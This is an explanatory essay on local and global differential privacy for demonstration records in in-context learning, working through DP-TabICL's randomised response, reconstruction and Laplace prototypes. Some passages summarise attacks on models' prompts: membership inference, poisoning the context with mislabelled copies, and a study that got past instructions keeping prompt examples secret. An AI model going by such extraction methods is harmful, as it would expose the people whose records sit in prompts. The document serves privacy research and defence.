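# Local versus global differential privacy for demonstration records in in-context learning: where the noise goes and what it costs in accuracy

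## What do local and global differential privacy promise for records placed in a prompt?

In-context learning gets a pretrained model to perform a new task without changing its weights. The model's input contains a few worked examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new case, and the model predicts the answer for the new case by following the pattern in the examples. The number of demonstrations is k, and a zero-shot prediction uses none. Because it requires no further training, in-context learning is a cheap way for an organisation to combine a general model with its own data.

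The records placed in a prompt are often rows of a table, and the rows often describe people. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one person's record. Under local differential privacy, each person randomises their own record before handing it over, so nobody else holds the true one. Under global differential privacy, which many authors call central, a trusted curator holds the true records and adds noise to whatever it releases. *DP-TabICL* (Carey, Bhaila and colleagues, 2024) presents one system of each kind for language models that classify table rows.

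### From a table row to a prompt

A language model takes text as input, so Carey and colleagues turn each row into sentences with a template, a fixed passage with gaps for the values. One of their eight datasets has 748 rows from a blood transfusion service, with four numbers and a yes-or-no label for each donor. For a donor who has given 12 times, 3,000 c.c. in all, most recently 2 months ago and first 30 months ago, the filled template introduces a blood donor, states "The donor has donated blood 12 times", and gives the other three numbers in similar sentences. It ends with the question of whether the donor gave blood in March 2007. In a demonstration, the true label follows as the answer. For a new donor, the answer is left blank, and the model fills in the one to which it assigns the highest probability given the demonstrations and the question.

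Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL (unrelated to DP-TabICL despite the similar name), take labelled rows directly as input, without turning them into sentences. They learn to predict labels by training on simulated tables. Carey and colleagues put at most eight demonstrations in a prompt, whereas a tabular foundation model routinely works from hundreds or thousands of rows. In both cases, the model needs the records, or something made from them, when it predicts.

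### What an undefended prompt gives away

An attacker can learn who is in the demonstrations without reading the prompt. The usual test is membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given person's record was used. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, ran such attacks on undefended in-context learning. Their attacker builds 128 practice sets of demonstrations, half of which include the target record. The attacker gives each set to the same frozen model, asks about the target, and notes the model's confidence in the target's true label. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the confidences with the target present and another to those with it absent, and checks which curve better explains the real service's answer.

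They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect attack gets 1. Averaged over five datasets, an attacker who only watches the predicted probabilities reached 0.73. One who sees nothing but the predicted label, and tests how stable it is under small changes to the record, reached 0.55, which is barely better than guessing. The average of 0.73 covers a wide range: 0.60 on the blood-donor table and 0.98 on a table of vehicles. (For the share of members caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, Wahdany and colleagues print two different averages for this same attack, 9.9% and 17.3%. The five per-dataset rates they list average to 17.3%.)

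The attack works much better if the attacker can write to the context. When 20 mislabelled copies of the target were added to the demonstrations, the average AUC rose to 0.96. The copies push the model towards the wrong label, and a genuine record with the right label counteracts them, which makes its presence easier to detect. A service that doesn't let outsiders add rows isn't exposed to this attack, so 0.73 is the fairer figure for it.

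There is less evidence on whether language models leak as much when they get the rows as text. Wahdany and colleagues tried one attack on one dataset of German credit applicants, adding wrongly labelled copies of the target until the prediction flipped and counting how many copies that took. The language models leaked, but less than TabPFN did. The attack reached an AUC of 0.74 against Google's Gemini and 0.73 against the open model OLMo, compared with 0.88 against TabPFN.

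Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, explain why asking about a person in the prompt raises the model's confidence in that person's label. They treat each demonstration as something like one small training step, which affects a prediction more when the demonstration is more similar to the question, and no record is more similar to the question than the record itself. By their argument, the effect should be hard to see once there are 32 or so demonstrations. That may be right for a typical record, but it is not a safe assumption for an unusual one. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, filled the context with 507 rows of maternal health data and examined records individually. For the most exposed record, attack accuracy came close to 100% against recent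 versions of both TabPFN and TabICL, which an average over all the records would have hidden.

A donor's chance of being in the prompt also depends on how the service picks its demonstrations. If it draws 8 at random from 598 donors, a given donor has about a 1.3% chance of being included for any one question. But many services pick the records most similar to the question, because that improves accuracy. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, point out that an attacker who asks about a record will then almost certainly get the service to retrieve it, even by paraphrasing it. Instructing the model to keep its examples secret doesn't help much either, since Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, got past such instructions with suitably worded questions.

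### The definition, for a dataset and for one person

Differential privacy replaces such instructions with randomness whose effect one can calculate. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something: a table of averages, say, or a set of demonstrations. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

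P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ O].

The privacy budget is ε. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data. At ε = 1, including one person's record can make any outcome at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. A looser version adds a small δ to the right-hand side, which permits rare failures. Carey and colleagues set δ to zero, while Wahdany and colleagues use 0.00001.

Suppose an attacker starts at even odds on whether a certain donor's record is in the data. Under a privacy budget of ε, the release can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the release turns out to be and whatever else the attacker knows about the other donors. The attacker ends up at most 73% sure at ε = 1, 99.3% sure at ε = 5, and 99.995% sure at ε = 10. Carey and colleagues ran experiments at budgets up to 50. At 25 the permitted factor is already about 72 billion, so the guarantee at that end of the range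 is almost meaningless. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack may fall far short of them.

By the same reasoning, an attack that raises false alarms on 1% of non-members can catch at most 2.7% of members at ε = 1. Choi and colleagues use this bound to audit private systems by computing the smallest ε consistent with a successful attack's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The poisoning attack above caught 75.4% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is impossible under any procedure with ε below ln 75.4 ≈ 4.3.

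Differential privacy does not hide general facts about donors. If the demonstrations show that recent donors tend to give again, anyone can apply that pattern to a recent donor who never contributed a record, and differential privacy does not count this as a leak.

For local differential privacy the dataset shrinks to one person. Zheng and colleagues state the condition for a randomised procedure Q that turns a person's true value into a report. For any two values a and a′ that the person might have, and any set O of possible reports,

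Q(O | a) ≤ e^ε × Q(O | a′).

Under local differential privacy, someone who reads a donor's report cannot tell with confidence which value lay behind it. For a yes-or-no label, the donor can achieve this with randomised response, giving the true answer with a known probability and the other answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the donor gives the true answer 73% of the time and the false one 27%, a ratio of 2.72.

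The blogger Ted stresses in *Local vs. central differential privacy* that people agree on the definition of differential privacy but apply it in different settings. The local setting is more demanding. If every report satisfies the local condition at ε, then changing one person's value changes one report, so the whole collection is also ε-private. Global privacy does not imply local privacy, because a curator who publishes private averages has still seen everyone's row.

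Papers also differ in how much of the record their stated budget covers, so the same ε can describe protection for one column in one paper and for a whole row in another. Zheng and colleagues randomise only the label and send the rest of each demonstration to the model unchanged, on the view that the input merely identifies the person and the label is the sensitive part. Carey and colleagues randomise every feature and the label, so their budget has to cover all of them.

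### Two meanings of "neighbouring"

"Differ in one person's record" has two readings, and they lead to different numbers. D′ can be D with one record added or removed, or it can be the same size as D with one record's value changed. The 2023 paper *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* gives the standard names, unbounded for adding or removing and bounded for replacing. The clearest difference it notes is that only the unbounded version protects the number of records in the database.

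For example, a curator might count the donors who gave blood in March 2007 and those who did not. Adding a person changes one of the two counts by one. Replacing a person who gave with one who did not changes both counts by one, for a total change of two. If the curator adds noise in proportion to that total, replacement requires twice as much noise for the same ε. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that, in general, a procedure with budget ε under adding and removing has budget 2ε under replacement, because a replacement can be treated as a removal followed by an addition.

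Papers differ in how they define neighboring datasets for global differential privacy. Carey and colleagues and Wahdany and colleagues add or remove a record, while Choi and colleagues and Alrawajfeh and colleagues replace one. Local differential privacy always uses replacement, because it compares two values that the same person might hold and does not hide that the person sent a report. So when Carey and colleagues test both placements at ε = 1, the global system may guarantee only ε = 2 under the replacement definition that applies to the local one.

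### How budgets add up

Real systems touch the data more than once, and four rules settle the total.

Under sequential composition, the privacy budgets of releases that draw on the same people add up. If a curator publishes a noisy summary of each of the four donor features and of the label, using ε = 0.2 for each, the total is 1. Budgets also add over time, so a donor whose record goes into one release at ε = 1 this year and another at ε = 1 next year has a combined limit of 2.

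Parallel composition applies to releases about separate groups. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) states that if no person belongs to more than one group, the total budget is the largest of the groups' budgets, not their sum. For example, if one summary covers the donors who gave in March 2007 and another covers those who did not, each at ε = 1, the total is still 1. This rule lets the global version of DP-TabICL make demonstrations from several groups without increasing the total ε. However, the rule assumes the add-or-remove convention. If one person's record is instead replaced with another's, the replacement can remove a person from one group and add a person to the other, which changes both summaries and raises the total to 2.

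Post-processing, meaning any computation on a release that is already private, does not increase ε. A curator who has released noisy averages at ε = 1 can raise a negative age to zero, write the averages into sentences, send them to a model and let people ask ten thousand questions, and the total remains 1. Other systems go back to the true records for every question and add noise to each answer. At ε = 0.01 per question, such a system uses up a privacy budget of 1 after a hundred questions under plain sequential composition and then has to stop.

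Amplification by subsampling rewards a curator who uses only a random part of the data. Suppose each record enters the sample with probability q, and the procedure run on the sample has budget ε. With probability 1 − q a given person is not in the sample and cannot affect the output, and with probability q the ratio is at most e^ε. Averaging the two gives a ratio of at most 1 + q(e^ε − 1), and so a new budget of

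ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

Sampling 10% of the records lowers ε = 1 to 0.159, but the benefit fades quickly as budgets grow, and ε = 10 falls only to 7.7. Carey and colleagues sampled about 10% of their three largest tables and about half of the small ones, which lowers ε = 1 to 0.62 on the blood-donor table. They label their accuracy results with the budget before this correction, so the global system's true guarantee is stronger than the label indicates. The discrepancy over neighbouring datasets has the opposite effect, making the global guarantee look stronger than it is.

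Subsampling improves privacy only if nobody outside learns whose records were sampled. A trusted curator can draw the sample and keep it secret. Under local privacy, the collector already has everyone's report, so using only a tenth of the reports doesn't protect anyone better against the collector.

### Who sees the true record

Local and global differential privacy differ most in whom a person has to trust with their record. Besides that person, the parties are the collector who gathers the data, the provider who runs the model, and the user who asks it questions.

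| Where the noise goes | What the collector sees | What the model provider sees | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | True records | True records | Answers based on true records |
| Global, on the model's answers | True records | True records | Noisy answers |
| Global, before the prompt | True records | Noisy group summaries | Answers based on the summaries |
| Local, before collection | Randomised reports | Rows derived from the reports | Answers based on those rows |

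Global privacy does not by itself keep records from the model provider. Carey and colleagues point out that several earlier schemes for private prompts trust the model with the data and protect only its output. They instead treat the model as untrusted, and both of their systems add noise before any text reaches it. When another company runs the model, adding noise at this stage determines whether that company receives patients' original records. It matters little when a hospital runs the model on its own machines, because the hospital is both collector and provider.

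Global differential privacy relies on a trusted curator to hold the true records. OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes a trusted curator as one who applies differential privacy correctly, and an adversarial curator as one who tries to breach it. The global guarantee covers only the release, so a break-in at the curator's database exposes every true record whatever the value of ε. Under local privacy, a thief would find only randomised reports.

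The US standards agency NIST describes combining differential privacy with secure computation, in which several parties compute a result jointly without a single trusted curator. This keeps most of the benefits of the local and global models, but the computation usually runs several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. DP-TabICL does not use secure computation.

Neither placement of the noise protects the query. Carey and colleagues consider the query non-sensitive and send it to the model without noise, and Kulkarni and colleagues assume that users trust the server with what they ask. But in a table-classification service, the query is a person's record. When a clinic asks about a new patient, 30,000 earlier patients may have a formal guarantee, while the new patient's values go to the model provider exactly as the clinic typed them.

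## How are records perturbed before collection and turned into demonstrations?

In LDP-TabICL, the local half of DP-TabICL, each person reduces their row to yes-or-no answers, randomises every answer and sends the result. The collector uses the randomised rows to estimate the true table as a whole, draws k rows from that estimate and writes them as sentences. Carey and colleagues simulated the collection because their eight datasets already existed. They randomised every row once and did not use the originals again.

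### Reducing each value to a yes or a no

A numeric feature becomes a statement about whether the value is above or below the mean. A categorical feature becomes one yes-or-no column for each value it can take (one-hot encoding). The donor in the earlier template example, who had donated 12 times, becomes someone who has given 6 or more times and more than 1,379 c.c., last gave less than 10 months ago, and first gave less than 34 months ago.

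Reducing each number to above or below a threshold discards a lot of information, even if no noise is added afterwards. A donor with 6 donations looks the same as one with 40. In the diabetes table, a patient's blood sugar two hours after a glucose drink becomes "more than 121" or "less than 121" milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 125 is normal and one of 195 is just short of the usual diagnostic cut-off of 200, but both become "more than 121". A language model may well have learned those clinical cut-offs in pretraining, but it can't apply them without the actual reading. Carey and colleagues reduce the query in the same way, so it loses information too.

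Their privacy budget does not account for computing the mean. People need this threshold before they can answer, but under genuine local collection nobody has seen the true values needed to compute it. The blood-donor thresholds match the averages of the real table. A real collector would have to take the thresholds from public knowledge, or use part of the budget on a first round of questions to estimate them.

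### Randomised response

The noise comes from randomized response, a survey technique about four decades older than differential privacy. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) to get honest answers to embarrassing questions, which people tend to dodge or answer falsely. In the main version, the respondent uses a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. The interviewer can't see the result, and the respondent says only whether it matches their own group. In an equivalent version, the respondent uses the spinner to decide whether to make a true statement about their group (with probability p) or a false one. LDP-TabICL uses this second version, with a computer's random numbers in place of the spinner. At p = 1 the method is an ordinary interview, and at p = 0.5 the answers carry no information.

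Warner hoped that people would be more honest if each answer revealed less, and calculated how much this could improve the estimate. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 respondents belong to group A, and that a tenth of group B would claim to belong to A in an ordinary interview. If everyone answered truthfully with the spinner, p = 0.8 would cut the mean squared error to 0.37 times the ordinary survey's, but p = 0.6 would raise it to 3.4 times. Carey and colleagues couldn't observe any such gain, because their respondents had already answered. At strict privacy budgets their p is much closer to 0.5 than in either of Warner's examples, so greater honesty would probably not make up for the noise.

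For an attribute with U possible values and a budget of ε, the respondent reports

- the true value with probability p = e^ε / (U − 1 + e^ε),
- each of the other U − 1 values with probability q = 1 / (U − 1 + e^ε).

Each person sends their true value with probability p and each other possible value with probability q, where p/q = e^ε and the probabilities of all possible reports add up to 1. A report of "yes" therefore has probability p if the sender's true value is "yes" and q otherwise. For any two true values, the probabilities of the same report differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the condition for local differential privacy. The same bound holds for a set of reports because it holds for each report in the set. At ε = 1, the chance of sending the true value falls from 73% with two possible values to 48% with four.

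### Splitting the budget over the row

LDP-TabICL protects the whole row, so it randomises each feature and the label independently, each with its own budget ε_i. The probability of reporting a given row is therefore the product of the probabilities of its parts. For two true rows that differ in every attribute, the ratio of these probabilities is at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × …, which is e raised to the sum of the budgets, so the budgets must add up to the total ε.

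Suppose a table has twelve yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, and the total budget is ε = 1. Splitting the budget equally over the 13 attributes gives each one 1/13, or about 0.077. Since e^0.077 is about 1.08, each reported value is true with probability 1.08/2.08, or 51.9%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On average, each row has more than six false values out of 13, and only about one row in 5,000 is entirely true.

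The table below shows how the chance of a true answer falls as the number of attributes grows. The last column gives the number of possible rows, which matters for reconstruction.

| Yes-or-no attributes, with the label | True answers at total ε = 1 | True answers at total ε = 10 | Possible rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.995% | 2 |
| 5 (blood donors) | 55.0% | 88.1% | 32 |
| 9 (diabetes) | 52.8% | 75.2% | 512 |
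| 13 | 51.9% | 68.3% | 8,192 |
| 15 (the largest Carey and colleagues allow) | 51.7% | 66.1% | 32,768 |

In *PriTabICL*, Shah, Bramblett and colleagues (2026) make the small budget left for each feature one of their two main criticisms of DP-TabICL. This small budget also makes it hard to avoid splitting numeric features into only two bands. With four bands, a budget of 0.077 would return the true band 26.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

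Randomising each attribute separately is simple but does not make the best use of the privacy budget. *Privacy-Optimized Randomized Response for Sharing Multi-Attribute Data* (2024) treats the row as one combined answer and designs the randomisation for all attributes together, which leaves a larger budget for each attribute at the same total.

### Recovering the share of a single attribute

The features and labels in these rows are barely related, so Carey and colleagues add a reconstruction step instead of giving the rows directly to a model. The collector knows the probabilities p and q, so it can estimate the distribution of true values from the distribution of reports, but it cannot recover any one person's true values.

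Suppose that 250 of 1,000 donors gave blood in March 2007, and that they randomise this one answer at ε = 1, so p = 0.731 and q = 0.269. About 183 of the 250 truthfully report "yes". About 202 of the other 750 falsely report "yes". The collector receives 385 yeses, more than half of them false, and a raw count would put the share at 38.5%. But the collector knows that the expected share of yeses is q + (p − q) × (true share). Solving for the true share gives

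true share ≈ (reported share − q) / (p − q) = (0.385 − 0.269) / 0.462 ≈ 0.25.

Warner's 1965 estimator is the same formula. In matrix form, let P be the two-by-two matrix with p on the diagonal and q elsewhere. Multiplying the true shares by P gives the expected reported shares, and multiplying the reported shares by the inverse of P estimates the true shares. For these numbers, the inverse has 1.582 on the diagonal and −0.582 elsewhere.

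Those negative entries can make an estimate fall below zero. If only 240 of the 1,000 reports were yeses, the formula would put the share of donors at about −6%. In *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response*, Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues (2026) show that the estimate for a value almost nobody holds is negative about half the time, however many people take part.

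They compare three repairs. The first sets negative shares to zero and rescales the rest, the second picks the nearest valid set of shares, and the third computes the shares that make the observed reports most likely. Which of the first two is more accurate depends on how concentrated the true distribution is, and the third's accuracy is always between theirs. Any repair introduces some bias, because it raises negative estimates without lowering others to match. Carey and colleagues do not say which repair they used.

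### Recovering the joint table

To build useful demonstrations, the collector needs the joint distribution, which is the share of records with each combination of values. A useful demonstration has a label that fits its features, and the collector can't tell which labels fit which features from the share of each value alone.

In this example, donors randomise two attributes: whether they gave recently and whether they gave in March 2007. Each is randomised at ε = 1, so the total budget is 2. The four true shares below are invented for illustration. The reported shares are what the collector should expect to receive.

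| Gave recently | Gave in March 2007 | True share | Expected reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Yes | No | 0.300 | 0.292 |
| No | Yes | 0.050 | 0.176 |
| No | No | 0.450 | 0.324 |

In the true records, 40% of recent donors gave again, compared with 10% of the others. In the perturbed reports, the figures are 42% and 35%, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 6. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Randomized Response*, prove the general rule for two separately randomised attributes. For yes-or-no values, randomisation multiplies their covariance, a measure of how strongly they vary together, by (p − q) once for each attribute. In the example with 13 attributes and ε = 1, p − q is 0.038, so the 30-point gap would shrink to less than 0.05 points. Shah and colleagues also object that perturbing attributes independently can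 destroy the links between features and labels, which is clearly true of the rows as the collector receives them.

The inverse can undo this shrinkage. Because each person randomises the two attributes independently, the probability that one combination turns into another is the product of two probabilities from the small tables. A true "yes, yes" arrives intact with probability p² = 0.534, with one particular answer flipped with probability pq = 0.197, and as "no, no" with probability q² = 0.072. The four-by-four table of all such products is the Kronecker product of the two small tables, written P₁ ⊗ P₂. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small inverses, so the collector never has to invert anything larger than two by two. The entries needed for the "yes, yes" share are 1.582² = 2.503, 1.582 × (−0.582) = −0.921 (twice), and (−0.582)² = 0.339. The estimate is

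2.503 × 0.208 − 0.921 × 0.292 − 0.921 × 0.176 + 0.339 × 0.324 ≈ 0.20,

which is the true share, up to rounding.

When each attribute is randomised separately, the collector can still estimate the joint distribution if each person's answers arrive together as a row, because the Kronecker inverse gives an unbiased estimate of the share of every combination of answers. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas write that separate randomisation loses the joint distribution and leaves only the shares of single attributes, but this is true only if the collector keeps nothing more than a separate tally for each attribute.

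An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but it can be far from correct for the one dataset the collector has. Carey and colleagues say that reconstruction essentially negates the effects of the noise. The two-attribute example supports them because I used the expected reports, but the same inverse amplifies the chance errors in real reports. With 13 attributes at ε = 1 and tens of thousands of people, these errors overwhelm the estimated joint table.

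### Why Carey and colleagues stop at 14 features

Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the size of the joint table, from 2⁵ = 32 combinations for four donor features and a label to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for fourteen features and a label. Carey and colleagues limit their tables to 14 features to keep the reconstruction feasible, dropping or merging features where a dataset has more. The Kronecker matrix for 14 features and a label has about 1.07 billion entries, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. With 20 features, it would take up 35 terabytes.

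The collector could avoid building that matrix, which is made of two-by-two pieces, by applying the small inverses one attribute at a time. This takes 15 passes over 32,768 numbers and is nearly instant. It would raise the limit but not remove it, because the number of combinations still doubles with each added feature while the number of people stays the same. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas say there must be far more people than combinations. Carey and colleagues' census table has 30,162 rows for building demonstrations, already fewer than the 32,768 combinations that 14 features and a label allow.

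One-hot encoding makes the joint table larger than it needs to be. In the car table, the buying price has four levels, from low to very high. Encoding it as four yes-or-no columns multiplies the size of the joint table by 16, although 12 of the 16 patterns are impossible because a car has only one price. Applying randomised response directly to the four levels would multiply it by only four. Carey and colleagues' formula for U values already covers this case, but their experiments used only two-valued attributes.

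In a later comparison, Wahdany and colleagues tested their own method against the global version but left out LDP-TabICL, the local version, because its table grows exponentially with the number of binary features.

Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas propose getting around the limit by splitting the attributes into clusters and reconstructing a separate small table for each. Their algorithm starts with each attribute in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two most strongly related clusters, as long as the merged table stays below a set size. The collector can learn which attributes are related from a first round of randomised answers, because randomising all attributes equally weakens every covariance but keeps their order. That round uses some of the privacy budget, and people then have to report a second time. In demonstrations, any feature outside the label's cluster loses its connection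 to the label, so a collector would probably want to force the most predictive features into that cluster, even if they are more strongly related to other attributes.

### Drawing demonstrations from the estimate

Once the collector has an estimated share for every combination, it can rebuild a table of any size. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas describe the simplest way, which is to repeat each combination in proportion to its share. Carey and colleagues then draw k rows at random from the rebuilt table and insert them into the text template. No row in the rebuilt table belongs to a particular person, although one may happen to match someone's true record.

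Some demonstrations match no real record. Carey and colleagues print two blood-donor demonstrations made at ε = 5, and both describe a person who has donated 6 or more times but has given less than 1,379 c.c. in total. This is impossible because each donation in the table is 250 c.c., so six donations come to 1,500 c.c. For the same reason, half of the 32 combinations have a true share of zero. By Pinzón and colleagues' argument, the estimate for each of these is positive about half the time, and setting the negative estimates to zero leaves the positive ones in place. One of the car demonstrations gives the buying price as "unknown", which is not a price level in the original data. This probably happened because none of the row's one-hot price columns came back as a yes.

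The collector can draw any number of demonstrations without increasing ε, because reconstruction and sampling use only reports that each person has already randomised, and so count as post-processing. Carey and colleagues drew a fresh set of demonstrations for every test question in their local system, but reused a single set for all questions in their global system, because a new set would have required another release from the true records.

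The collector is equally free in choosing demonstrations. Carey and colleagues point out that the collector could group the rebuilt rows and pick those closest to the query, which would expose people if the rows were true records. The collector could also change the template, switch to another model, or try k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and keep whichever works best.

The collector has to use the same reports to compare values of k, because a person who randomises the same row afresh for a second collection uses more of the privacy budget. The collector also needs labelled cases to find out which k works best. If those cases are other people's true records, the choice of k depends on data that no privacy budget covers. Scoring each k on the randomised reports would avoid this, but when 48% of the labels are false, the scores would hardly separate a good k from a bad one.

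## How does a trusted curator turn records into noisy group statistics?

In GDP-TabICL, the global version of DP-TabICL, people hand over their true rows and the curator adds noise afterwards. The prompt contains prototypes, which are demonstrations that each describe the average member of a group, rather than real or reconstructed rows. Carey and colleagues give two examples for the census table Adult, which has 12 features per person and a label for whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. At ε = 5, the prototype for the higher earners is a 42-year-old married white man with a bachelor's degree, an executive job, a capital gain of $3,948.34 and an 89-hour working week.

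### From rows to prototypes

The curator builds the prompt in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the table. On Adult, each of the 30,162 rows enters with probability 0.1, which gives about 3,016 rows.
2. Split the sample into k groups, one for each demonstration.
3. For each group, compute a noisy average of every numeric feature and a noisy most common value of every categorical feature, including the label.
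4. Correct impossible results, for example by raising a negative age to zero.
5. Write each group's values into the text template.
6. Put the same k prototypes in front of every query.

The curator groups records by the label and a few chosen columns. With k = 1, the whole sample is one group. For k = 2 on Adult, the curator separates the people who earned more than $50,000 from the rest. For k = 4 the curator also divides by sex, and for k = 8 by race as well (white or non-white). On the blood-donor table, the extra columns are the number of donations and the months since the last one.

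Unlike the local version, the trusted-curator version keeps ages in years and countries by name, and it has no joint table that doubles in size with every added feature. The query also keeps its exact values.

### The Laplace mechanism

All the noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. If its scale is b, the density at z is e^(−|z|/b) / (2b). The noise's magnitude averages b, exceeds b about 37% of the time, and exceeds 3b about 5% of the time.

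The curator sets b using the sensitivity Δ of the statistic, which is the most that adding or removing one person can change its value. The mechanism releases the true value plus Laplace noise of scale b = Δ/ε. Suppose the true value is f with a certain donor in the table and f′ without. The density at any output o is proportional to e^(−|o − f|ε/Δ) with the donor and e^(−|o − f′|ε/Δ) without. Since f and f′ are at most Δ apart, the exponents differ by at most ε and the densities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy, with δ = 0.

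The noise scale does not depend on how many people the statistic covers, so noise that makes a count of 15 people useless has little effect on a count of 15,000.

Each prototype has F features and a label, which all describe the same people, so their privacy budgets add up. Carey and colleagues split the total equally, giving each attribute ξ = ε/(F + 1). On Adult at ε = 1, this is 1/13 ≈ 0.077. Each person belongs to only one of the k groups, so parallel composition applies and the groups don't divide the budget further.

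If the curator accepts a small δ, other ways of adding up budgets can require less noise. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains that the noise per statistic grows in proportion to the number of statistics under basic composition, but only as its square root under advanced composition. However, the advanced rule has a large constant. With a total ε of 1 and δ = 0.00001, Steinke's formula allows each of 13 attributes a budget of only 0.057, less than the 0.077 from dividing ε equally. The advanced rule starts to help at about 24 attributes, more than any of the eight tables has.

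### Categories: a noisy histogram

For a categorical feature, the curator counts the group's rows for each possible value, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ξ to every count, and writes the value with the largest noisy count into the prototype. Adding one person raises one count by one, so Δ = 1. Because each person appears in only one cell, releasing the whole histogram uses a privacy budget of ξ, however many cells it has. Picking the largest count is post-processing, so it uses no more of the budget.

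On Adult at ε = 1, the noise scale is 13, which is harmless in a large group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that 66.9% of the people in Adult are men. The whole sample therefore has about 2,018 men and 998 women, and noise of 13 won't change which group is larger.

Noise can hide the most common value when a group is small and the column has many categories. The histogram for Adult's country column must include all 41 values, even those that nobody in the group holds, because otherwise the appearance of a rare country would prove that someone from it was in the data. In a group of 15 people, 14 of them from the United States, the largest noise among the other 40 cells is typically about 44, so the United States would have the highest noisy count less than one time in ten.

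Some prototypes would be odd even without noise. The one that Carey and colleagues print for lower earners is listed as never married and also as the husband of someone in his household. This likely happens because the curator takes the most common value of each column separately, and many people in the group have never married while many others are husbands. Noise is an unlikely cause because the group has over 2,000 people and the noise on each count is only about 3 at ε = 5.

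### Numbers: a noisy sum over a noisy count

An average is harder, because one very large value could move it by any amount. The usual remedy, which *Universal Private Estimators* (2021) sets out formally, is clipping: the curator fixes a lower bound L and an upper bound U, raises any value below L to L, and lowers any value above U to U. The curator then spends half of ξ on the sum of the clipped values and half on the number of rows:

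- noisy sum = true sum + Laplace noise of scale (U − L)/(ξ/2)
- noisy count = true count + Laplace noise of scale 1/(ξ/2)

The prototype gets the first divided by the second.

For age on Adult, Carey and colleagues suggest bounds of 0 and 120. At ε = 1, half of ξ is 1/26, so the noise on the sum has scale 120 × 26 = 3,120 years and the noise on the count has scale 26. The noise on the sum moves the average by about 3,120/3,016, or 1 year, if all 3,016 sampled rows are in one group, and by about 8 years if they are split into eight equal groups of 377. In the eight-group case, the noisy count adds a smaller error of about 2.7 years to each average if the average age is 39.

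But the eight groups differ greatly in size. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) counts 1,179 women earning more than $50,000 among Adult's 32,561 training rows, or about 109 in a sample of 3,016. If 14% of these women are non-white, the share that Le Quy and colleagues report for the whole table, the smallest group has about 15 rows. The table below shows the typical error from the noise on the sum at ε = 1, using bounds of $0 and $99,999 for capital gain, which is its range in the data.

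| Group | Rows | Error in average age | Error in average capital gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample (k = 1) | 3,016 | 1 year | $860 |
| One of eight equal groups | 377 | 8 years | $6,900 |
| Women earning over $50,000 (a group at k = 4) | 109 | 29 years | $23,900 |
| The non-white women among them (a group at k = 8) | 15 | 208 years | $173,000 |

The average capital gain over everyone is about $1,092, so the error is nearly as large as the average itself even when the whole sample forms one group. In the group of 15, the noisy count is zero or negative 28% of the time, and dividing by it then gives a meaningless average. Adding demonstrations therefore makes them noisier, which doesn't happen in the local version.

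A better estimator would reduce these errors without weakening privacy. In *Mean estimation in the add-remove model of differential privacy*, Kulesza, Suresh and Wang (2023) take the noisy sum divided by the noisy count as a baseline and make two improvements. The first is to subtract the midpoint of the range from every value. Ages between 0 and 120 become numbers between −60 and 60, so one person can change the sum by at most 60.

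The second change replaces the sum and the count with two other totals. The curator rescales each age to a number x between 0 and 1, then adds up x in one total and 1 − x in the other. Each new person raises the two totals by exactly 1 combined, so the curator can release both with noise of scale 1/ξ, without halving the budget. The average is the first total divided by the sum of the two, scaled back to years.

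For a group of 377 people with an average age of 39 and ξ = 1/13, their formulas give a standard error of about 6.2 years with the first change alone and 4.4 with the second. The method in GDP-TabICL has a standard error of about 12.3 years, which is larger than the 8 years above because it includes the noise on the count and because the standard deviation of Laplace noise is 1.41 times its scale. Kulesza and colleagues prove that a version of their second method with a specially shaped noise distribution has the smallest possible worst-case error on large datasets.

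### Printed prototypes that the stated noise cannot explain

At ε = 5 and k = 2, the stated noise should be mild on Adult. Even with bounds of 0 and 168 hours, it would shift the higher earners' average working week by about 1.2 hours. If the true average were 50 hours, a noisy average of 89 would require an error more than 30 times that size, which Laplace noise practically never produces.

The diabetes and housing prototypes that Carey and colleagues print have the same problem. One diabetic patient has a body mass index of 106.39, though the average in that table is about 32 and the stated noise would move it by about 3 points. The two Californian housing blocks have median household incomes of $1.7 million and $3.1 million, compared with a table average of about $40,000, and the less valuable block has the higher income. The average bank balance of −€817.14, however, is unremarkable if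 the bounds span €100,000, because that small group would then get noise of about €1,600.

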